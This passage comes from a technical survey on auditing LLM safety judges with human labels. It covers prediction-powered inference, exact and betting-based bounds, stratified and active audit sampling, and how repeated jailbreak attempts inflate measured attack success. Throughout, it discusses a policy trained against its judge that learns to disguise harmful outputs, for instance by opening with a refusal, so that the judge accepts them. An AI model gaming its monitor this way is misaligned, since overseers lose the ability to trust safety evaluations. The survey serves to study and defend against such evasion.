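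Tuning the estimate doesn't help. When the judge and reviewers agree on every audited output, the tuning weight estimated from the audit is close to 1, which gives plain PPI. By the planning formula from Chen and colleagues, this judge should cut the number of labels needed by about two thirds, but the formula relies on the normal approximation, which fails here. Coverage would be better if reviewers worked without the judge. Their 200 labels would include three harmful outputs on average, and the usual interval would contain the truth about 80% of the time. Coverage is worse with a good judge because the interval's width depends on the errors the audit finds, and a good judge makes fewer of them.

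### Coverage in experiments

The closest published test is in *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which estimated the share of fraudulent transactions among 142,404 credit-card payments, 223 of which were fraudulent. Wu and colleagues labelled 2.5% of the transactions, about 3,560, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true share 92.1% of the time, both for PPI and for a random sample analysed without predictions. Coverage fell to between 63% and 82% for three methods that were more likely to label transactions the model was unsure about. Wu and colleagues suspect these methods too often passed over frauds the model had confidently misjudged. The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%.

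The random samples did fairly well because they contained 5.6 frauds on average, so very few contained none. In the invented example, an audit contains only one missed failure on average. The expected number of errors in the audit is therefore a better guide to the interval's reliability than the number of labels.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* that an unbiased variance estimate is not enough to ensure correct coverage either. They used 19 question-answering systems, with human verdicts on whether the cited evidence supported each of 1,000 answers per system. They repeatedly revealed 250 of those verdicts and computed 95% intervals, using a method whose estimate and variance estimate are both unbiased. Coverage was only 85% to 93%. It rose to between 94% and 95% when they kept the same point estimates but used a reference variance computed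 from all the verdicts. The variance estimates were right on average because a few large values offset many small ones. Depending on the system, 27% to 46% of the variance estimates were less than half the reference value.

Ordinary evaluations without a judge have the same weakness. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated models whose true accuracy was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Few of the models had an accuracy near 0 or 1, where the interval can shrink to zero width, so 92.5% overstates the coverage for models that rarely fail.

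In Fiedler's simulations, tuned PPI's coverage stayed near its nominal 95% throughout, but this result doesn't carry over to a judge that rarely errs. In one of the two sets of simulations, the first model's judge was wrong on 35% of outputs, so even a small audit would contain many such errors.

### Exact bounds

The evaluator can replace the normal approximation with the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of finding $k$ missed failures among $n$ randomly drawn outputs. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound $u$ is the missed-failure rate at which an audit would have only a 5% chance of finding $k$ or fewer:

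$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^{i}(1-u)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

If the audit finds none, only the first term remains, and

$$u = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 200 clean audits the bound is 1.49%. Adding it to the judge's average gives a failure rate of at most $1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5\%$, since false alarms could only lower the total. This bound holds with at least 95% confidence for any true rate and any audit size. Bowyer and colleagues find Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary. They prefer either the Wilson interval, an approximation that keeps a nonzero width when the audit finds no missed failures, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. After 200 clean audits the choice hardly matters, because all three two-sided 95% intervals have upper ends between 1.8% and 1.9%.

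Bounding the missed-failure rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean audits, and bounding it at 0.01% takes about 30,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to whole benchmarks. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, too few to bound the rate at 0.1%.

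Those 3,000 audits must also find no missed failures. If they find one, the requirement rises to about 4,740. Even if the true rate is 0.05%, half the target, 3,000 audits have only a 22% chance of finding none. An evaluator who hopes to show that the rate is below 0.1% therefore needs either a policy far safer than that or many more labels.

Kaur also warns that benchmark prompts often come from a few templates, so their failures cluster. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the variance is 1.9 times what the binomial formula assumes. Clustering weakens any claim about new prompts, but it doesn't affect a bound on the stored outputs alone, as long as the evaluator draws individual outputs at random.

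Direct sampling becomes impractical for still rarer failures. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) artificially raise a model's failure rate, using the change that safety fine-tuning made to its token probabilities. They then measure the raised rate and extrapolate back to the normal one. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and up to about 1,000 labelled outputs were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 100,000. But extrapolation gives no guaranteed bound. People would also have to label the outputs, since a judge that accepts disguised harm would probably accept it in the amplified outputs too.

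### Using the false alarms as well

Adding the missed-failure bound to the judge's average ignores false alarms, so the result is needlessly high when the judge raises many of them. To count both kinds of error, the evaluator needs an interval for the average of $D = Y - f$, the quantity used in the correction term. The binomial formula doesn't apply because $D$ can take three values (1, 0 and $-1$), but other methods work for any bounded quantity without assuming a normal distribution.

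The oldest, Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the range of $D$. After 200 audits without an error, its 95% upper bound on the average is 17 points, which is useless. An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance $\hat V$:

$$\bar D + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{14\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The last term keeps the bound from collapsing when $\hat V$ is zero, but it adds 8.7 points after 200 clean audits at $\alpha = 0.05$. The limit in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) implies that a two-sided 95% interval of this kind stays about 50% wider than the normal one even in large samples.

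Betting intervals can be much tighter. To test whether the average of $D$ could be $m$ or more, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each audited output that $D$ will be lower than $m$. After $n$ outputs the gambler has

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+b\,(m-D_i)\bigr), \qquad 0 \le b \le \frac{1}{1-m},$$

where $b$ is the size of the bet. If the true average is $m$ or more, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The evaluator can therefore rule out any $m$ at which that happens.

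With the largest permitted bet, each clean output multiplies the gambler's money by $1/(1-m)$. After 200 clean outputs, this rules out any $m$ above 1.49%, which is exactly the binomial bound. But one missed failure would bankrupt the gambler. Betting half as much gives a bound of 2.9% after a clean audit and 3.6% after one missed failure. False alarms win the gambler money, which lowers the bound.

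Much of the recent work is about choosing the bets. *STaR-Bets* (2025) designs them for small samples of a known size, while *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) aims for intervals that are also as narrow as the normal interval in large samples. Betting also lets an evaluator who finds a missed failure extend the audit without invalidating the result, because the 5% limit applies to the whole sequence of bets.

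### Auditing accepted and flagged outputs separately

A random audit spends its labels on accepted and flagged outputs in whatever proportion they occur. The evaluator can instead draw a separate random sample from each group. Let $w_F$ and $w_A$ be the shares of outputs that the judge flags and accepts, and $p_F$ and $p_A$ the harmful share within each group. The failure rate is

$$\theta = w_F\,p_F + w_A\,p_A.$$

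The judge's verdicts give the two weights, and the reviewers' labels estimate the two harmful shares without bias.

This is a simple case of stratified PPI, which Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) set out in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. Their method divides the outputs into groups in advance, computes a PPI estimate with its own tuning weight in each group, and averages the estimates, weighted by group size. If the groups are the judge's yes-or-no verdicts, every output in a group has the same verdict, so the tuning weight has no effect. Judges that give probabilities allow finer groups, but tuning may still add little. Once Liu and colleagues had divided outputs into ten score groups, the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5% in their main comparisons.

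Finer groups also contain fewer labels each. In one test by Fisch and colleagues, spreading 100 labels over 40 groups left 30 groups with just two labels each. Their interval is valid only for large samples, so a group where the audit finds no errors still contributes a variance of zero.

Exact bounds avoid this problem. The evaluator calculates a 97.5% upper bound for each group, $u_F$ and $u_A$. Each has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so with at least 95% confidence

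$$\theta \le w_F\,u_F + w_A\,u_A.$$

When the judge flags few outputs, it can be better to count all of those as harmful and use every label on accepted outputs. The bound on the failure rate among accepted outputs can then use the full 5% error probability. In the example with rare missed failures, a typical audit of 200 accepted outputs finds one harmful output, which gives an upper bound of 3.3% on the overall failure rate. Without the judge, a typical sample of 200 labeled outputs would include three harmful ones and give a bound of 3.8%.

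For the trained policy in the running example, the judge no longer helps. In a typical sample, reviewers find 15 harmful outputs among 373 accepted ones and 9 among 27 flagged ones. The combined bound is then 7.9%, whereas 400 labels drawn from all outputs, 20 of them harmful, give 7.2%. The combined bound is higher because it allows for both groups' harm rates being at their upper limits at once, and the judge's verdicts are now too uninformative to offset this.

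### Dividing the labels

For the smallest standard error, the number of labels in each group should be proportional to

$$w_g\sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)},$$

the group's size times the standard deviation of its human labels. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. It favours large groups and groups in which harmful and harmless outputs are mixed. The table applies it to the running example.

| Running example, 400 human labels | Before training | After training |
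|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs, of which harmful | 640, 450 | 290, 100 |
| Accepted outputs, of which harmful | 9,360, 50 | 9,710, 400 |
| Best division, flagged and accepted | 120 and 280 | 27 and 373 |
| Standard error with the best division | 0.52 points | 1.04 points |
| Standard error with the division that was best before training | 0.52 points | 1.16 points |
| Standard error of tuned PPI with a random audit | 0.70 points | 1.06 points |

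Before training, the best division gives 30% of the labels to the flagged group, which contains only 6% of the outputs. Training mainly removes the harm that the judge flags, so afterwards the accepted group contains 80% of the harmful outputs instead of 10%, and should get 93% of the labels. An evaluator who keeps the old division gets a standard error of 1.16 points, higher than the 1.09 from ignoring the judge.

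Neyman allocation requires the harmful share in each group, which the evaluator doesn't know. Estimating it from a small pilot audit is risky when missed failures are rare. Before training, a pilot of 100 accepted outputs has a 59% chance of containing no harmful ones. If it contains none, the estimated standard deviation for the accepted group would be zero, and the formula would allocate no further labels to that group.

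Relying on the judge's confidence can cause the same mistake. For one question-answering system, Liu and colleagues divided 250 labels according to how much variation the automatic scores predicted. The top group's scores were close to 1, so the rule cut its labels from 25 to 5, even though people rejected 23% of the group's answers. The mean squared error was 72% higher than with a proportional division. Making the scores artificially more confident increased the error in 26 of 27 comparisons. Training a policy against its judge may have a similar effect, because the policy learns to write outputs that the judge confidently accepts.

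It is safer to use an upper bound on the accepted group's harmful share in the formula than an estimate. If a pilot of 100 accepted outputs finds no harmful ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3%. If the flagged group is the same as before training, the formula would then assign about 85% of the remaining labels to the accepted outputs.

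## Can audits be aimed at suspicious outputs?

An evaluator can go further than splitting labels between accepted and flagged outputs by giving each output its own probability of being audited, high where the judge seems likely to be wrong and low where it seems reliable. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) showed how to do this without biasing the estimate. In its experiments, the method sometimes needed over 80% fewer labels than random sampling without a model. These savings depend on the judge being less certain about the outputs it gets wrong, and training a policy against the judge weakens that relationship.

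### Giving each output its own audit probability

Let $\pi_i$ be the *audit probability* of output $i$, the chance that reviewers label it. Let $\xi_i$ be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - f_i)\right).$$

As in PPI, the estimate uses the judge's verdict for every output. For each output that reviewers have read, the formula adds their label minus the verdict, divided by the output's audit probability. This division is called inverse-probability weighting. A missed failure that had a 1 in 200 chance of an audit counts 200 times, because on average 199 others like it went unread.

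Since $\xi_i$ is 1 with probability $\pi_i$, the ratio $\xi_i/\pi_i$ averages 1. Each term in the sum therefore averages $f_i + (Y_i - f_i) = Y_i$, so the estimate equals the true failure rate on average, however bad the judge is. If every output has the same audit probability, $n/N$, the formula reduces to plain PPI.

Suppose reviewers label all 290 outputs that the judge flags from the trained policy in the running example, and a random 0.5% of the 9,710 that it accepts. Of the roughly 339 labeled outputs, about 102 are harmful. Without the weights, the estimated failure rate would be 30%, six times the true rate.

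The evaluator has to record the audit probabilities correctly. If accepted outputs had a 0.5% chance of being audited but the evaluator logged 1%, each missed failure counts half as much as it should, and the estimate averages 3% instead of 5%.

An output's audit probability also has to be fixed before anyone sees the label. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, do this by drawing a random number for each output and sending the output to a reviewer if the number is below its audit probability. If reviewers drop outputs they find hard to classify, the real probability depends on the label, and the recorded probability no longer corrects for the selection.

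As in any random audit, every output must have a nonzero probability of being audited. The probabilities can depend on earlier labels, because $\xi_i/\pi_i$ still averages 1 given everything the evaluator knows before each draw. For example, an evaluator who finds several missed failures of one kind can then audit similar outputs more often.

### Where should the labels go?

If the draws are independent and the evaluator cares only about the stored outputs, the variance is

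$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\pi}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Y_i - f_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right).$$

Generalizing to similar prompts adds $\operatorname{Var}(Y)/N$, which is small here. Only outputs that the judge got wrong contribute to the sum, and those with a lower audit probability contribute more.

Let $e_i$ be the chance that the judge is wrong about an output with the features of output $i$. The best rule minimizes the sum of $e_i/\pi_i$ for a given expected number of labels, which requires $e_i/\pi_i^2$ to be the same for every output. It follows that

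$$\pi_i \propto \sqrt{e_i}.$$

If the judge is four times as likely to be wrong on one output as on another, the first should be twice as likely to be audited. In the example, before training, the judge is wrong on 30% of the outputs it flags and 0.5% of those it accepts. With 339 labels, the best rule gives each flagged output an 18% chance of an audit and each accepted output a 2.4% chance. This gives a standard error of 0.54 points, compared with 0.83 under uniform auditing, where every output has the same chance.

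In practice $e_i$ is unknown, and the usual substitute is the judge's own confidence. For a judge that reports a probability $p$ of harm, Zrnic and Candès use the score $2\min(p, 1-p)$, which is 1 when $p = 0.5$ and 0 when the judge is certain, and set the audit probability in proportion to it. But this score is proportional to the chance of error rather than to its square root, so confident verdicts get too few audits even when the confidence is justified. Suppose the judge in the example reports a 70% chance of harm for each flagged output and 0.5% for each accepted one, which is about right before training. A flagged output is then 60 times as likely to be audited as an accepted one, while the ideal ratio is about 7.5. The standard error is 0.85 points, slightly worse than with uniform auditing.

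Experiments have also found little benefit from using a model's confidence to choose which outputs to audit. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran Zrnic and Candès's published code on the same survey data. Uniform auditing gave slightly narrower intervals than the recommended rule, which is half uniform and half guided by uncertainty. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, the widths were similar, and uniform auditing often gave the narrower intervals. Gao and colleagues compared several rules in a simulation with three judges. Auditing outputs on which the judges were undecided did about as well as uniform auditing, and auditing those on which they disagreed did markedly worse.

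### When the policy has learned to look safe

The judge's confidence becomes a worse guide after training. Suppose it now assigns a harm probability of only 0.15% to each output it accepts, although 4.1% of them are harmful, and still assigns 70% to each output it flags. Flagged outputs then score 200 times as high as accepted ones, and a budget of about 339 labels covers all 290 flagged outputs but only 0.5% of the accepted ones, about 49. This is the audit in which 30% of the raw labels were "harmful".

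The audit corrects all 190 false alarms exactly. The 400 missed failures each had a 1 in 200 chance of an audit, so the standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{400 \times 199}}{10{,}000} \approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8 points. Uniform auditing with the same number of labels has a standard error of 1.3 points. In effect, the evaluator has spent 290 of the 339 labels on the group that contains 100 of the 500 harmful outputs.

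On average, the audit finds two missed failures, each of which adds two percentage points to the estimated failure rate. In 13% of audits it finds none, and the estimate is 1.0%. In 27% it finds one, and the estimate is 3.0%. In another 27% it finds two, and the estimate is 5.0%, the true rate. In the remaining third, the estimate is 7% or more. The estimate is unbiased, but it varies so much that few evaluators would want to rely on a single audit.

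If the audit finds no missed failures, the usual 95% interval shrinks to a single point, here 1.0%, as it does when missed failures are rare. The usual intervals contain the true rate about 86% of the time. An exact bound better reflects the uncertainty. If there were $M$ missed failures, the audit would overlook all of them with probability $0.995^{M}$, which falls to 5% at about $M = 598$. An audit that finds none can therefore rule out only more than about 598 missed failures, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.0%.

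Reichherzer and colleagues found the same instability in importance sampling, which also divides by sampling probabilities, when they estimated how often fine-tuned models fail at programming tasks. When their amplified sample contained few of the failures that the target model produces, the estimates were far below the directly counted rate. They could also be far above it if a rare failure was sampled once and accounted for the whole estimate.

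The credit-card data that Wu and colleagues used suggest that a modest minimum probability does not solve this. The uncertainty-guided methods whose intervals so often missed the true fraud rate already gave half their weight to uniform sampling. In the fixed-order version, this gave every transaction at least a 1.25% chance of being audited. If the 39 frauds that the model had confidently classified as legitimate were all at that minimum, an audit would miss all 39 of them 61% of the time.

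### Mixing in uniform auditing

Zrnic and Candès anticipated that a model might be confidently wrong. Their remedy is to blend the uncertainty-guided probabilities with uniform ones:

$$\pi_i^{(\tau)} = (1-\tau)\,\pi_i + \tau\,\frac{n}{N}.$$

Every output then has an audit probability of at least $\tau n/N$. No error can count more than $1/\tau$ times as much as it would under uniform auditing, so the standard error is at most about $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ times as large. With $\tau = 0.5$, their default when labels arrive one at a time, the standard error is at most about 41% larger than under uniform auditing.

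The table applies different rules to the trained policy in the running example. All figures are illustrative.

| Rule, with about 339 labels | Flagged outputs audited | Accepted outputs audited | Standard error | Chance of finding no missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by the judge's confidence | 290 | 49 | 2.8 points | 13% |
| Half guided, half uniform | 150 | 189 | 1.4 points | 0.04% |
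| Uniform | 10 | 329 | 1.3 points | under 0.001% |
| Best for these two groups | 36 | 303 | 1.2 points | under 0.001% |

An even blend removes most of the damage but is still slightly worse than uniform auditing. The best blend, about 91% uniform, still only achieves a standard error of 1.17 points, about what 339 randomly chosen human labels would give without any judge.

To find the best blend, the evaluator needs to know how often the judge is wrong about the outputs it accepts, which is the main thing the audit is supposed to measure. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimate the error rates from an initial batch of labels and allow for those estimates being wrong. For each possible blend, they work out the variance under the least favourable error rates within a set distance $c$ of the estimates, and choose the blend for which this worst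 case is smallest. With distance measured in the usual Euclidean way, the quantity to minimize is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat e_i}{\pi_i} + c\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\pi_i^2}}.$$

The second term penalizes small audit probabilities even where the estimated error rate is zero. A larger $c$ pushes the blend toward uniform auditing.

They tested this on a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election, estimating how many people approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. A model predicted each person's answer from demographic information, and each sampling method determined whose real answers were collected. When the model was trained on little data, its uncertainty estimates were poor, and sampling by uncertainty did worse than uniform sampling. A few people had extremely low sampling probabilities, so their answers received very large weights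 when they were drawn. The robust method did better than both. In another test, sampling by uncertainty overtook uniform sampling only as the initial batch grew, while the robust method was never worse than either.

Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which texts people would label for political bias, politeness and misinformation. Sampling this way often gave wide intervals, because the model was overconfident and many texts had tiny sampling probabilities. The robust method was almost never worse than uniform sampling.

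These results are encouraging, but the guarantee has limits that matter when a model exploits its judge. It holds only for large samples, and only if the error estimates converge on the true error rates. The researchers also warn that a poorly chosen allowance for error can leave the blend too close to uniform auditing or too far from it.

The initial labels must also come from the trained policy, since older labels describe errors it may no longer make. A random 100 of its outputs would include about four missed failures, enough to show that the accepted outputs need attention. If only 0.5% of outputs were missed failures, most batches of 100 would contain none, and only the allowance $c$ would keep the audit probabilities of accepted outputs from falling too low. Li and colleagues choose $c$ by cross-validation, but that would have to use the same labels, which would misleadingly show no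 missed failures.

### Learning from labels as they arrive

In the sequential version of Zrnic and Candès's method, the evaluator goes through the outputs in a fixed order and decides whether to audit each one. An output skipped early on cannot be audited later, even if subsequent labels show that it deserves attention. Pro-Active Inference, the method Wu and colleagues developed, chooses the next output from everything not yet audited. At step $t$, it draws output $I_t$ with probability $q_t(I_t)$ and computes

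$$\phi_t = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{audited}} Y_i + \sum_{\text{not audited}} f_i\right) + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{Y_{I_t} - f_{I_t}}{q_t(I_t)}.$$

The bracket uses human labels where they exist and predictions elsewhere, and the last term corrects the predictions using the new label. Every $\phi_t$ is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, and the final estimate is their average. The predictions can improve as labels come in, provided that $\phi_t$ uses predictions made before the new label. Each remaining output's chance of selection must be at least $\tau$ times what it would be under uniform sampling, and the experiments used $\tau = 0.5$.

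In theory, Pro-Active Inference improves most on the older method, which decides separately whether to audit each output, when the predictor's errors point the same way. This happens when a policy has learned to produce missed failures and avoid false alarms. Part of the older method's variance comes from not knowing how many errors the audit will include. If all errors had the same sign and the evaluator could sample outputs exactly in proportion to the size of their errors, every draw in Pro-Active Inference would give the right answer. But the evaluator would need to know where the errors are, so a judge that is confidently wrong offers little of this advantage.

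Wu and colleagues got mixed results when they tested Pro-Active Inference on real data. Outside the credit-card data, where coverage had failed, it gave narrower intervals than the fixed-order method at every budget on five of seven datasets. But on two of the seven, it was worse at every budget than random sampling that ignored the predictions, and on three it was mostly or always worse than PPI. On those three, updating the predictor with new labels tended to make its predictions worse, and the disadvantage against PPI disappeared when the researchers stopped updating it.

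*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) used past benchmark results, covering more than 4,400 models and 21,500 questions, to choose which questions to put to a new language model. The method matched the precision of uniform sampling with as little as a fifth of the questions. Past results are useful because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. A developer could similarly use the failures of earlier checkpoints to choose prompts for a safety audit, but the gains would shrink if training had moved the failures to other prompts or changed their form.

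The more promising use of past labels is to learn what the judge misses. The rule that did best in Gao and colleagues' simulation uses earlier audits to estimate how much human labels vary among similar items, and audits more heavily where that variation is higher. It does not use the judges' uncertainty. It performed almost as well as a rule given the true variation, and needed about 10% fewer labels than uniform auditing to reach an interval six points wide.

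The gain could be much larger for an exploited judge if reviewers recognize the disguise. Suppose 1,000 of the accepted outputs in the example open with a refusal and then continue, and all 400 disguised outputs are among them. After finding a few failures of this kind that the judge missed, the evaluator audits each output in that group with 18% probability, each flagged output with 24% and every other output with 1%. This again takes about 339 labels, and the standard error falls to 0.49 points, compared with 1.3 for uniform auditing.

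The 1% minimum protects against a second disguise that nobody has noticed yet. But each missed failure among those 8,710 outputs would count 100 times, so the estimate would again be noisy if the second disguise were common. If it were rare, the audit could easily miss it.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

An evaluator who reads labels as they arrive will want to stop once the result is clear. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow this, because its guarantee covers a single look at a sample size chosen in advance. If the evaluator checks the interval at ten equally spaced points, there is about a 19% chance that it excludes the true value at least once. The temptation to stop early is stronger when missed failures are rare, because the interval is narrowest before the audit has found any. A rule that stops when the interval is narrow enough would often stop at that point.

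A *confidence sequence* solves this. It is a series of intervals, one for each stage of the audit, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the evaluator can check the interval after every label and stop at any time. The betting method produces one if the evaluator updates the gambler's money after every label.

Election officials have a similar problem when they check a reported result by hand. *RiLACS* (2021) proposes drawing ballots at random and confirming the result as soon as every value in the confidence sequence's current interval agrees with it. This keeps the chance of confirming a wrong result below a limit fixed in advance, and officials who want more assurance can keep counting without weakening the guarantee. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to company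 accounts, where auditors may use an AI system's predictions to decide which transactions to examine. The method learns to ignore the predictions if they are unrelated to the actual errors.

Early stopping can save many labels when a policy is clearly unsafe. Without the judge, a fixed-size audit needed 415 human labels for an 80% chance of detecting that the trained policy exceeds a 2% failure limit. In a sequential audit, the evaluator starts with an imaginary $1, bets on each label that the failure rate is above 2%, and stops when the $1 has grown to $40. This rule keeps the risk of wrongly concluding that the policy exceeds the limit to at most 2.5%. If the true rate is 5% and the bets are suited to that rate, the audit takes about 250 labels on average. Some audits would take far longer, and less suitable bets would raise the average.

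Gao and colleagues combine early stopping with adaptive auditing. They audit uniformly until they have at least 30 labels, then adjust the audit probabilities and their use of the judges' verdicts after each batch. On Chatbot Arena votes, they estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people, using predictions from three cheaper models. Their method reached an interval ten points wide after about 870 human labels. The best competing method, Li and colleagues' robust sampling adapted for early stopping, needed about 1,100. At the same width, the savings in labels were about 15% for the political leaning of news articles and 17% for misinformation in headlines. Coverage stayed above 95% throughout, including in simulations where all the judges failed on the same 8% of items.

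The true values in these tests were 62%, 52% and 55%, so none of the tests involved rare events. An interval ten points wide is too wide to be of much use for a failure rate of 5%. The judges had also not been used to train anything, so the savings may not carry over to an exploited judge, though the coverage guarantee still holds.

A low minimum audit probability also makes confidence sequences wide. If an output had a 0.5% chance of an audit, a missed failure counts 200 times, so a gambler betting that the failure rate is low can risk only about half a cent per dollar on that output without the chance of losing everything. Cruder methods give even wider intervals. In their benchmark study, Wu and colleagues calculated that with 1,200 labels and a blend that was 5% uniform, a standard inequality would give a 95% interval extending 157 percentage points either side of the estimate, which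 is wider than the whole range from 0 to 100%.

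## How does red-teaming distort the measured attack success rate?

Red teams usually make many attempts at each harmful request and count the request as a success if the judge flags any of the responses. Under that rule, false alarms can account for most of the reported successes even when they are too rare to change the average over responses much. Human audits could correct this, but they often cover only flagged responses, which leaves out the harmful responses the judge missed.

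### How repeated attempts multiply false alarms

Suppose a policy gives only harmless responses to a request, and the judge wrongly flags each one with probability $a$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-a)^k.$$

With a 1% false-alarm rate and 100 attempts, the red team would record a false success with probability $1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. Attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* make up to 10,000 attempts on one request. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over that many attempts, the judge could raise no more than one false alarm in about 195,000 harmless responses.

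Suppose the 10,000 outputs in the running example, before training, came from 100 requests with 100 attempts each. Five requests produce harm every time and the other 95 never do, so the failure rate is still 5%. The judge flags 2% of harmless outputs, and its average over all attempts is still 6.4%. But each of the 95 harmless requests has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, so about 82 of them are counted as successful attacks. With the five harmful requests included, the measured attack success rate is about 87%, while the true rate is 5%.

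That calculation spreads the false alarms evenly over the requests. If all 190 fell on ten requests, the reported rate would be only 15%. Some real judges seem closer to the concentrated case. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, collected 150 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model to each of 5,694 prompts, and their judge flagged at least one response to 27% of the prompts. If every harmless response had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 78% of the prompts would have had a flag. The judge's false alarms must have been much rarer than that, or concentrated on a minority of prompts.

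Some judges raise false alarms even on requests that the model almost always handles safely. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) collected 10,000 responses from a small model to each of 400 harmful requests. One of its two judges, Granite Guardian, flagged at least one response to every request. On the 20 requests where attacks were least successful, it flagged about 1.4% of responses. The researchers read 97 responses to those requests that Granite had flagged and the other judge had not, and found two harmful. At that false-alarm rate, 100 attempts would produce at least one false success on about three quarters of such requests.

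Some false alarms come from randomness in the judge, which may give different verdicts on the same response. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes querying the judge several times and counting an attack as successful only if every verdict is "harmful". This removes flags that occur by chance, but a harmless response that the judge flags every time still counts as a success. The stricter rule also misses more harmful responses, because a single "harmless" verdict clears a response.

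### What reviewers found among flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, first posted in March 2026, measured how often a judge's flags are wrong under attack. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The StrongREJECT judge selected outputs for labelling. Reviewers scored each output from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The scores measured willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

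The researchers labelled 2,370 flagged outputs themselves and hired people to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The paper also gives the total as 6,442 in one place, apparently a misprint. Reviewers found 1,437 outputs (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, but the paper prints these percentages the wrong way round.

Four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) then classified 2,746 of the labelled outputs. Half of these were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the main text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy also depended on the model under attack. For undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of the largest Gemma model's. Changing the threshold for flagging an output would not have helped much. On Llama's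 outputs, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

These figures describe outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged, and that selection alone pushes accuracy toward 50%. The judge in the running example is right on 97.6% of all outputs before training. On a balanced set of outputs that it had flagged itself, it would score exactly 50%, because it would label them all harmful. Another judge that tends to make the same mistakes would score close to that. The result shows that once one judge has counted a response as a successful attack, a second judge's label adds little information. It does not show that the four judges are near chance on everything a model writes, most of which may be easy to classify.

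Attack success rates depend on these flagged outputs, so false alarms can change which attack looks strongest. In the paper's highlighted comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct.

Multiplying by precision is a rough correction, because precision is measured per output and the success rate is measured per request. A request with many flagged outputs is more likely to have produced real harm than a request with one, so the researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request. If each flag were right 22% of the time, independently of the others, ten flags would include at least one harmful output 92% of the time. But if the policy refuses a request every time, all ten flags are false alarms, so someone still has to read the flagged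 outputs.

The judge's errors can also leave rankings unchanged. For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, a person labelled 250 responses from four experimental conditions. The judge agreed with 80% of the labels. Replacing its verdicts with human ones would have raised the success rate in three conditions and lowered it in the fourth, by 2 to 7 percentage points, which is too little to change the main ordering. The researchers could establish that these shifts were small only by labelling responses from each condition.

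### Why labelling only flagged outputs hides missed failures

Reading flagged outputs is enough to measure a judge's precision but not its catch rate, usually called *recall*, which also depends on the harmful outputs the judge accepted.

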